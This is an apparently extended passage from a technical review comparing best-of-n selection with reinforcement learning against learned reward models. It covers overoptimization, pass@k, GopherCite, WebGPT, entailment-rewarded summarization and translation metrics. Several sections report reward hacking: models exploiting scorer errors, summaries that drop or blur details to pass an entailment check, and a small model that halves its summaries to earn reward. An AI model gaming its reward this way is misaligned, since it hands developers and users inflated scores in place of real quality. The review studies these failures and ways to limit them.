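These results all describe the ideal solution to the RL objective, which real training may not reach. By definition, no method can have a higher average score than ideal RL at the same KL divergence. Yang and colleagues note that best-of-n often scores higher than real RL algorithms at the same divergence, so those algorithms must have fallen short of the ideal. Some developers also turn off the KL penalty, as Li and colleagues did in their factuality experiments. The ideal policy would then always give the top-scoring answer, but the actual result depends largely on when training stops.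 A long run can move much further from the base model than best-of-n can with a practical n.

KL divergence does not fully measure how the outputs differ. Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length that the estimated KL divergence barely reflected.

The theorems also treat each prompt separately, but Beirami and colleagues point out that in practice training can only optimize an average over many prompts. The trained model then has to generalize to new prompts, as does a model fine-tuned on selected answers.

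Most of this work assumes that the score equals true quality. If the scorer swapped the scores of A and B, the two methods would still be wrong about equally often, with best-of-4 returning the wrong answer 94% of the time and ideal RL 91% of the time. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and study how far soft best-of-n falls short of the best possible true quality when the scorer is flawed. They find that choosing less strictly among the draws can reduce this shortfall, especially with a poor scorer.

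### Whether RL can go beyond the base model

In the ideal solution, an answer with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability. This rules out very little, because a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability. It matters more whether the base model would produce the answer in a realistic number of draws.

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely. Repeated RL steps have no such limit, but the model has to produce a good answer before training can reward it. If a correct answer has probability 0.001, a group of eight draws contains it less than 1% of the time. Training on easier problems might also help indirectly, by teaching the model steps that make the solution to a harder one more likely.

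Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by RL to get correct final answers, mainly in mathematics but also in programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k draws is correct. The RL models did better with one draw, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 draws.

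For example, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems, and RL raises the chance to 90% on six of them but lowers it to zero on the other four. With one draw per problem, the RL model solves 54% of the problems on average and the base model 5%. With 128 draws per problem, the RL model solves 60% and the base model nearly 100%.

A base model might also reach the right number through faulty reasoning, especially over many draws. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 on which it was right less than 5% of the time, and 24 of these had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The RL model had valid solutions for 23 out of 25. On problems from a much harder competition, the base model had valid solutions for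 five of the six that could be judged, and the RL model for four of six. These samples are small, but they give no sign that the base model relied more on luck. Guessing is also unlikely to explain correct answers in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, but often reduces the range of problems it can solve. The ideal RL solution can't explain this narrowing. With scores of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, it raises the chance of success on every question the base model sometimes answers correctly, so pass@k would never fall. The narrowing must come from how training works in practice, for instance from changes that help on some problems and hurt on others. DeepMind's GopherCite also lost variety after RL.

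Narrower coverage matters in practice only if a developer can pick out the correct answer. A base model that finds one valid solution in 128 attempts is useful with a reliable test, such as a program's test suite. Without such a test, most users would be better off with the RL model.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a later reply, shows that training that includes RL can extend a model's reasoning beyond what the base model can do. The method first uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the limit of the base model's ability, then gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and finally uses RL to consolidate the new reasoning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

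The two findings are compatible. Yue and colleagues also report that distillation from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning. In the curriculum method, the teacher may likewise supply what the model could not find alone. The reply shows that the base model's limits can be overcome, but not that RL on the model's own answers can do it.

### Reasoning and missing facts

Both papers study reasoning, and their results apply only partly to factual knowledge. A model can sometimes solve a new mathematics problem by combining steps it already knows, but it can't work out an obscure person's birth year if it never learned it.

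Pass@k is also a poor test of factual knowledge. If a model guesses evenly among 100 plausible years, 128 draws include the right one 72% of the time. In mathematics, a researcher can rule out a lucky guess by reading the reasoning, but a bare date has no reasoning to check.

RL could still teach the model a fact during training. If the model happened to guess the right year, the score would make that year more likely the next time the question appeared, though this would be a slow way to learn a single date. On new questions, a model trained this way can become more accurate by recalling what it knows more reliably or by leaving out what it doesn't know. The results for Qwen3-8B on PopQA fit the second explanation, because the model gave far fewer wrong answers after training but no more correct ones.

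Learning from a teacher expanded what models could do in reasoning, but this benefit may not extend to factual writing either. In the FLAME pilot, it made Llama-2's biographies less accurate.

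## How a scorer's errors affect filtering and training

Suppose that the scorer in the three-answer example wrongly gives B, the plausible falsehood, a score of 0.9. The correct answer still has 0.8 and "I don't know" 0.5. With these scores, the methods give the following results:

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Best-of-4 | 6% | 94% | under 1% |
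| Ideal RL, β = 0.1 | 18% | 81% | under 1% |
| Threshold filter, cut-off 0.85 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Best-of-4 and RL both magnify the error. RL does slightly less damage here because the gap between 0.9 and 0.8 is small. The threshold filter withholds every correct answer, but it doesn't show the wrong one more often than the base model does.

### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

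Real scorers are right about many answers and wrong about others, so optimizing the score may help at first and do harm later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better, and used these comparisons to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, with either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

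In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and R the gain in the average gold score. The curves that fitted best were

- best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)
- RL: R = d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. If a were 0.8 and b were 0.2, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 draws, and the gain would be gone at 16 nats, or more than 20 million draws. The RL curve bends more gently because ln d grows more slowly than d. The RL formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

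Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both gave higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

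RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. Best-of-n's divergence grows with the logarithm of n, while RL's grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimized, since a model can change in ways that affect neither score. The methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. RL began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but it peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n.

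Adding the popular KL penalty to RL raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it did little more than stopping training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their PPO settings.

### Why true quality falls

Random errors alone can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with a variance of 1. On average, half of any gain in score is noise. Best-of-16 would raise the score by 2.5 points and true quality by 1.25, whereas a perfect scorer would raise true quality by 1.77. This noise reduces the gain in true quality, but selecting more strictly would still never lower average true quality.

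Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to a different problem. As optimization moves the answers away from those the reward model was trained on, the patterns it learned stop holding. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length when extra length no longer helps. Similarly, a factuality reward may favour claims that are true but add little information.

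In one example, a small proxy scorer chose among sampled answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples it picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it picked a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions.

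The experiment is limited because its labels come from a gold model rather than people. These labels contain no noise, whereas human raters often disagree. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. But later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models trained with DPO and related methods also get worse as they move further from the starting model, even though these methods train no separate reward model.

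### Selecting less strictly

Best-of-n can start to do harm at a modest n when the reward model is trained on noisy labels. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues, who trained a reward model on data with 25% wrong labels, about the rate of disagreement among human raters. Performance declined once n exceeded 16.

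Regularized best-of-n applies a penalty to each answer's score before choosing. One version uses KL divergence, with a penalty of β · ln(1 / p) for an answer that the base model gives with probability p. Another uses the Wasserstein distance, which can account for how similar two answers are.

Suppose the base model also produces a gibberish answer once in 10,000 draws, and the scorer gives it 1.2. With β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.92 reduces that score to 0.28. The correct answer A falls from 0.8 to 0.68, so it now beats the gibberish. But B falls only from 0.9 to 0.83 and still wins. The penalty protects against rare answers with inflated scores, but it can't correct the scorer's error on an answer that the base model gives often. Increasing β would favour B even more, because B is the base model's most common answer.

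Soft best-of-n, which chooses among the draws at random but favours high scores, has the same limitation. At its least strict setting, it returns B as often as the base model does. Aminian and colleagues tested it with a one-billion-parameter language model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and used another language model to judge the results. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. Their theory compares upper limits on the loss in quality, so it shows when soft best-of-n has the better guarantee, not that it always gives better answers.

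*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results for robot-control models. Larger values of n increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too optimistic. The researchers tried four levels of softness with 75 candidates, and no level was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error. They describe the benefit as modest.

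### Reward-model ensembles

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose three reward models give A scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and give B scores of 1.6, 0.5 and 0.5. B still has the higher average (0.87 against 0.77) because one model badly overrates it, but A has the higher minimum (0.7 against 0.5).

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and ensembles of five reward models. They compared using the mean of the five scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed.

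In best-of-n, neither the minimum nor the disagreement penalty led to overoptimization, even with 12,500 draws, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. In PPO, the ensembles reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

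Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and turned each copy into five reward models for each task. The 25 reward models for a given size and task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

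Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked best. When the largest of these ensembles chose summaries in best-of-n, a larger reward model scored them above the starting model's summaries in 90% of comparisons. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. Ensembles also helped in RL, but they couldn't prevent errors that all their members shared. For example, about 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, compared with about half of the answers from a model trained with an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, but became shorter and contained fewer numbers when it was for factual consistency.

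The two studies differ partly because Coste and colleagues used an artificial gold model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human data and looked directly for changes in the outputs. Researchers also disagree about whether ensembles are practical. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls them impractical because organizations typically train only one reward model per domain, and it proposes a more pessimistic way to select answers with a single model. Coste and colleagues consider ensembles practical because fine-tuning copies of an existing model takes fairly little compute. But Eisenstein and colleagues found such ensembles less effective than ones that require several pretraining runs.

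### When an accurate scorer is a poor teacher

A scorer that ranks every answer correctly may still work much better for selection than for RL. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that such a scorer is always optimal for best-of-n. RL also needs the scores of different answers to be far enough apart.

Suppose a scorer gives A 0.502, "I don't know" 0.501 and B 0.500. Best-of-4 returns the correct answer 76% of the time, as it did with the original scores. In RL, however, the advantages are tiny, so the training step that earlier raised the probability of A from 30% to 38% would raise it to only 30.07%.

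Reward variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, over the answers that the model actually gives. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time RL needs for a given improvement. With everything else fixed, this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times as long.

Multiplying all the scores by a large number would solve the problem in the example. It wouldn't help if the scorer already uses a wide range but gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the language model being trained tends to produce. A reward model that works well for training one language model can therefore work poorly for another.

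The researchers tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and a strong reward model whose scores they treated as the true ones. They trained five imperfect reward models and created a sixth scorer by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. They put all the scorers on a common scale before training.

| Scorer | Pairs of the model's own answers ranked correctly | Reward variance |
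|---|---|---|
| Imperfect, highest variance | 66% | 0.63 |
| Imperfect, lowest variance | 59% | 0.31 |
| The true score | 100% | 0.26 |
| True order, smaller gaps | 100% | 0.11 |

The scorer that ranked outputs in the true order but with smaller gaps between scores improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate scorers did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, an imperfect reward model even worked better than the true score. This advantage was temporary, and with longer training on an imperfect scorer, true quality levelled off sooner and could decline.

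A scorer with high variance still needs to be accurate. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance public reward model produced the largest rise in that model's own score, but true quality didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate. Razin and colleagues found that accuracy and variance together predicted the early gain in true quality better than either alone, although they compared only a handful of scorers.

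A developer should therefore choose a scorer for its intended use. Best-of-n only requires the scorer to rank answers to the same prompt correctly, while RL also requires clear gaps between the scores of the model's usual answers.

### Optimized scores as measures of quality

Once a developer has optimized a system for a score, a high score is weaker evidence of quality. The system may have improved, or it may have found answers that the scorer overrates, and the developer can't tell which from the score alone.

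Machine translation offers a good test because it has many automatic metrics. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term metric interference for cases in which the same metric, or a related one, both shapes a system and evaluates it. In one experiment, a translation model wrote 20 versions of each sentence. A metric compared each version with the others and selected the one that agreed with them best. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, while chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a human one. These are the results for English to Chinese:

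| Selection method | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 43.45 |

Each metric gave its highest score to the system that used it for selection, and in every case the other two scores fell. For other language pairs, selecting with either COMET or BLEURT raised both scores. This is only weak evidence that the translations improved, because the two metrics have similar training data and architectures and may share biases. In a 2024 competition, a system that used COMET for selection came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human judges.

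Using metrics to select training data caused less distortion. Pombal and colleagues trained versions of a small model on 80,000 examples each, chosen from a pool of 10 million either at random or with a metric. Models trained on metric-selected data still did best on the metric used to select it, but they also scored higher than the model trained on random data on most metrics. This supports the gains Peter and colleagues reported from similar filtering. Pombal and colleagues did not test RL or preference training.

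Their remedy, MintAdjust, estimates the scores COMET would have given if nobody had used it to select translations. They train a statistical model on translations made without COMET to predict their COMET scores from several other metrics. For the system that did use COMET, they then replace the COMET scores with the model's predictions.

MintAdjust improved only slightly on unadjusted COMET. On a measure of agreement with human rankings, where 1 is perfect, MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and COMET scored 0.8277. For comparisons between strong systems, the scores were 0.685 and 0.678. None of the other metrics tested did better than COMET, so replacing it with any one of them didn't help. Some variants of MintAdjust scored as high as 0.866, but the researchers compared these on the same test data, so the best figure may be too optimistic.

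Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar problem in RL. A judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models detected less reward hacking than a general language model not trained on that data. VeriScore may also have missed reward hacking in the factuality experiments where it both provided the reward and graded the results. More generally, training a model on a detector's score can make the detector less reliable, although some probes still ranked answers well after researchers had used them as a reward.

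### Whether filtering is safer

The main argument for filtering being safer is that best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, however much the scorer overrates it. For example, the base model gives the gibberish answer once in 10,000 draws, and best-of-4 returns it 0.04% of the time whether its score is 1.2 or 2.0. The ideal RL policy with β = 0.1 returns it 0.3% of the time if its score is 1.2, but 91% of the time if its score is 2.0. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research showing that RL from human feedback can still lead to reward hacking when a scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligible.

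The effects of a scorer's errors also build up during training. If a model writes eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts, a flaw that appears once in 10,000 answers will turn up about eight times. If the scorer overrates the flawed answers, training on each one makes the flaw more likely in later answers. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, best-of-n sampling with 12,500 answers per prompt corresponded to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats from the initial model, while some PPO runs exceeded 150 nats. These figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that training can shift a model's outputs much further than filtering can.

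Threshold and claim filters are safer still in one respect, because when they act on a single answer they can't add falsehoods to it, and their mistakes mostly withhold true statements from the user. They can still distort what the user sees. If a filter passes only 5% of answers, each answer that passes is 20 times as common among the answers shown as among those the model wrote, and most of the answers shown may be overrated.

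The limit on best-of-n gives little protection when the scorer overrates a common mistake. In the example with B at 0.9, the wrong answer became almost certain even though its probability less than doubled, and best-of-4 did worse than ideal RL. The limit also disappears if the developer repeatedly trains the model on the selected answers.

Developers can also limit the pressure of training by stopping early, or by collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues' RL formula implies that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add b · d · ln k to the final gold score if a and b stayed the same. They did not test this prediction.

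To find the right stopping point, developers need a measure of true quality that they have not optimized. If they have one, they may prefer RL, which reached the higher peak in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise, best-of-n with a small n is more cautious, because an unnoticed error has a limited effect and developers can undo it by replacing the scorer.

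## Experiments that used one scorer for both training and filtering

A fair comparison needs four systems built from one model and one scorer: the original model and a version trained on the score, each tested both giving a single answer and with the scorer choosing among several answers. Several research teams have built most or all of these systems. Some measured factuality, meaning whether evidence supports what the model wrote. Others measured how useful people found the answers, or the quality of translations.

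### Answers with quoted evidence

DeepMind's GopherCite answers a question with a claim and a word-for-word quote from a web page to support it. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe how they built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters:

1. Gopher saw a few examples in its prompt and wrote answers with quotes. Paid raters marked an answer as plausible if it was a sensible reply to the question, and as supported if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.
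2. The researchers fine-tuned Gopher on answers that met both standards.
3. Raters compared pairs of answers. A reward model with 7 billion parameters learned from about 33,000 of these comparisons which answer they would prefer, and also learned to predict whether an answer was both supported and plausible.
4. The researchers used the reward model in two ways. They trained the supervised model further with RL, including a KL penalty, and they had the reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers.

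They tested the systems on 115 questions from Natural Questions, which mostly have short answers, and 121 from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations on Reddit. Three raters judged each answer, and the majority decided. These are the shares of answers they found both supported and plausible, with 90% confidence intervals:

| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one answer | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
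| RL model, one answer | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0% ± 6.1 | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
| RL model, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% ± 6.7 | 66.9% ± 7.0 |

On Natural Questions, RL raised the number of acceptable answers from 58 to 70, while best-of-64 raised it to 92. Their intervals don't overlap, so selection was clearly better than RL there. Selection was also ahead on ELI5, with 70 acceptable answers against 56 for RL, but the intervals overlap slightly.

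It is much less clear whether RL helps a system that already uses best-of-n. With RL added, the system gave six fewer acceptable answers on Natural Questions and eleven more on ELI5, and the intervals overlap in both cases. Comparing the systems question by question would be a more sensitive test, because they all answered the same questions. The last row for ELI5 also uses fewer draws than the row above it, but that doesn't explain the RL model's lead, since Menick and colleagues found that it beat the supervised model on ELI5 at every number of draws. However, they chose 64 and 16 draws because those numbers had worked best in their tests, so the top scores may be slightly too high.

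Part of the gain from best-of-64 may come from using more search results. For each draw, the system shows the model one page, working through the top results in turn. The reward model can therefore choose among answers based on several pages, some of which will contain better quotes than others. RL can't provide this advantage to a model that gives one answer based on one page.

### A similar result for usefulness

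*WebGPT* had reported a similar result a few months earlier. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to imitate people who answered questions using a text-based web browser. It then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers and used it for both RL and best-of-64. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's 68% of the time, and the RL model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time.

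Under the Bradley-Terry model, these percentages correspond to score gaps of 0.75 and 0.32, so best-of-64 gained more than twice as much as RL. They also imply that best-of-64 would beat the RL model in about 61% of direct comparisons. Raters agreed only 73% of the time, so even a large improvement would leave the preference rate well below 100%. The error bars in the *WebGPT* charts show one standard error.

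Raters judged overall usefulness, which depended heavily on factual support. The instructions told them to consider first whether an answer contained unsupported information, then whether it answered the core question, and only then its additional detail, coherence and irrelevant material. Because the final rating combines all of these, the 68% does not show how much more factual the selected answers were.

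*WebGPT* offers several possible reasons for the advantage of selection:

- Sixty-four attempts use more computation than one.
- Web browsing is unpredictable. With many attempts the system can visit more sites, and the reward model judges what it found with hindsight.
- Most of the reward model's training answers came from the imitation model and from best-of-n, so its scores may have been more reliable for those systems than for the RL model.
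- RL requires the researchers to tune many settings, and best-of-n does not.

RL moved further from the imitation model than best-of-64 did, despite its smaller gain. The researchers stopped the RL run at a KL divergence of about 12 nats per question, while best-of-64 can't exceed 3.2. The RL figure covers the whole browsing session, including changes to searches and clicks, many of which may not have affected the answer. Still, the difference fits Gao and colleagues' later finding that RL produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain.

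The comparison also depended on how well the researchers had tuned the imitation model. Adjusting its sampling temperature and the number of passes through the training data alone removed much of the RL model's initial lead.

### Why the gains do not add up

*WebGPT* reports that best-of-n sampling from the RL model was hardly better than from the imitation model. GopherCite's results on Natural Questions were similar. Both papers suggest that RL makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves less variety to select from. This explanation fits Yue and colleagues' results in mathematics, where RL models fell behind their base models when many answers were sampled.

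Menick and colleagues add a second explanation that applies only to their experiment. They cared most about longer explanations, so they gave ELI5 questions a larger share of the RL training, which may have made the model relatively weaker on Natural Questions. This would explain why RL improved best-of-n on ELI5 but not on Natural Questions. The loss of variety could also explain this if it mattered more for short factual answers, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

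Using the same scorer for both training and filtering may also compound its errors. RL trains the model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, including some that it overrates. Best-of-n then selects the highest-scoring of those answers, and the same scorer overrates the same ones again. There is a sign of this in the ELI5 results, where raters found fewer of the selected answers plausible as the number of draws from the RL model grew, and 16 draws gave better results than 64.

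How much RL helps therefore depends on how many answers the developer can generate per question. With a single answer, RL improved GopherCite by about ten percentage points on both sets of questions. With many answers to choose from, the effect of adding RL ranged from a possible gain to a possible loss.

### Declining questions with the same reward model

GopherCite can also decline to answer when the reward model's score for the selected answer falls below a threshold. When the system attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were supported and plausible. Without the threshold, the best figures were 80% and 67%.

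For every 100 questions, these rates work out roughly as follows:

| Test set | Good answers shown | Poor answers shown | Good answers withheld | Poor answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63 | 7 | 17 | 13 |
| ELI5 | 56 | 14 | 11 | 19 |

On Natural Questions, the filter withheld slightly more good answers than poor ones. It still did far better than chance, because over two fifths of the answers it withheld were poor, compared with only a fifth of all answers.

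Menick and colleagues used one reward-score cut-off for all questions, even though scores from reward models trained on comparisons have no common scale across prompts. The reward model's additional training to predict whether an answer was supported and plausible may have helped, because that judgment doesn't depend on a second answer. The reward score also worked better for filtering than the probability that either the supervised model or the RL model assigned to its own answer.

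In GopherCite, the researchers trained the model always to answer, so refusals came only from the cut-off. RL therefore could not have replaced this filter. Training with the binary retrieval-augmented reward, by contrast, taught a model to decline questions by itself.

### The gap between supported and true

An answer can have a convincing quote and still be false. Menick and colleagues showed this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Their supervised model with best-of-16 gave supported and plausible answers to 59.3% of the questions, but only 22.2% of its answers were both true and informative. Gopher without quotes reached 21.2% on that measure. More of Gopher's answers were true (31.0% against 22.4%), partly because it gave more noncommittal answers.

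When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported. The rater instructions referred to truth, but the training data contained no cases like these.

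Requiring the model to quote a source made the problem worse, because it is hard to find a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. The model did better when someone had written a correction it could quote. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, it answered "all of it" and quoted an article that debunks the ten-percent myth.

WebGPT's best-of-64 system did better on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Its raters had to judge how trustworthy each source was, which may have helped, but the two teams used different procedures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. WebGPT also made mistakes of this kind, including an answer, based on an unreliable page, that people can make wishes come true "by the power of thought".

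This test shows that a scorer trained on supporting quotes can give a high score to a false claim, and both RL and best-of-n would then favour that claim. Both teams ran the test on best-of-n systems without RL, so it doesn't show which use of the score produces more true answers.

### Reinforcement learning compared with selecting the training data

In summarization, researchers want to measure support itself, because a summary should contain only what is in the article. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023) used an entailment model both to select training data and as the reward for RL. Its main comparison doesn't include a system that picks the best of several finished summaries, so it covers only part of the choice between training and filtering.

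The experiments used XSum, a collection of BBC news articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary and the remaining text as the article. The opening sentence often contains facts missing from the remaining text, and human raters found only 23.6% of the original summaries fully supported by the article. A summarization model trained on these examples learns to add unsupported details.

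The summarization model and the entailment model each had 11 billion parameters. In the data-selection version, the researchers removed the 40% of training examples whose summaries the entailment model rejected, and trained the summarization model on the rest. In the RL versions, they first trained the summarization model on all the examples, then used RL to train it on summaries it generated. The reward was (1 − α) times the logarithm of the entailment probability, minus a KL penalty weighted by α. One RL version used α = 0.1, and the other used α = 0.2 and a lower sampling temperature.

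| Training | Accepted by the entailment model | Supported, according to people | Covers the main points, according to people | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all data | 63.9% | 27.3% ± 5.0 | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| Supervised, selected data | 74.5% | 31.3% ± 5.2 | 61.3% | 20.7 |
| RL, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% ± 5.5 | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| RL, weaker penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% ± 5.6 | 78.0% | 17.7 |

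The human figures come from 100 summaries with three ratings each. The 95% intervals were calculated as if all 300 ratings were independent, but ratings of the same summary are bound to be related. Even if all three raters had always agreed, the intervals would be ± 9.7 for the best RL model and ± 9.1 for data selection, and they wouldn't overlap. RL with the weaker penalty was therefore clearly better than data selection.

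Data selection could only choose from the original summaries. The entailment model accepted 60% of these, but people found only 23.6% of the original summaries fully supported. If the training examples resemble those that people rated, people would find at most about 39% of the selected examples fully supported. RL didn't have this limit because the scorer judged new summaries written by the model.

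True quality rose almost as much as the score that RL optimized. Compared with ordinary supervised training, the best RL model gained 31 points on the entailment model's score and 29 points in human judgments. The entailment model's pass rate was still far too high, at 95% of summaries when people accepted 57%. A smaller share of the gain from data selection was real, since it gained 11 points on the automatic measure and 4 in human judgments.

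Roit and colleagues also examined 60 cases in which the entailment model's label for a summary changed during RL, usually from not entailed to entailed. In 27 cases the new summary left out a detail. One mentioned the arrest of two people but not that it was "on suspicion of manslaughter". In 13 cases a vaguer phrase replaced a specific one. For example, two astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of landing in Florida. Other summaries made a different claim or named a different person.

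Much of what the model learned therefore resembles claim filtering, except that it rewrote sentences instead of deleting them. Raters nevertheless found that the summaries covered the main points better. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, was less successful. It learned to earn the reward by writing summaries half as long as the original ones.

The best model still produced 39 summaries out of 100 that most raters judged unsupported. In 28 of these, the error was a local addition, usually a name, number, place or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish Ambassador, a detail that Roit and colleagues regard as correct but that the article never mentioned. GopherCite's Red Bull example had the reverse problem, a false statement that the source supported. The entailment model had accepted most of the summaries with such additions, perhaps because its scores reflected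 facts learned in training as well as the article. Best-of-n sampling with the same scorer would have the same weakness.

Best-of-n might still have matched RL in other respects. Of the supervised model's summaries, 64% passed the entailment model. If draws for the same article were independent, at least one of four would pass 98% of the time, which is more often than the RL model's summaries passed. Real draws for one article tend to share mistakes, so the true rate would be lower. Passing the entailment model is also a much weaker standard than satisfying human raters.

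### Translation and the choice of metric

In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) used the same scorer, COMET-QE, to select training data, to train the model with RL and to choose among finished translations. COMET-QE doesn't need a human translation for comparison. They chose among the finished translations with best-of-100 sampling, which translation researchers call reranking.

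The paper measures translation quality only with automatic metrics and gives no confidence intervals for them. The following results are for English-to-German news. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human translation, and the other three metrics are neural networks.

| System | COMET-QE | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training data | 39.5 | 84.4 | 74.7 | 35.0 |
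| Selected data | 42.0 | 85.5 | 75.9 | 35.5 |
| Selected data, then RL | 44.7 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 36.0 |
| Selected data, then reranking | 53.8 | 87.1 | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| Selected data, then RL and reranking | 53.2 | 87.3 | 76.3 | 32.7 |

Selecting the data improved every metric, even though it cut the number of sentence pairs from 4.5 million to 500,000. RL on all the data raised COMET about as much, but it hardly changed BLEURT and lowered BLEU.

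Whether RL or reranking did better depends on the metric. Reranking raised COMET-QE by 11.8 points and RL raised it by 2.7, but both methods had optimized COMET-QE. Reranking also did better on COMET, though COMET is closely related to COMET-QE. Neither method improved BLEURT, and BLEU fell by 4.0 points with reranking and rose by 0.5 with RL.

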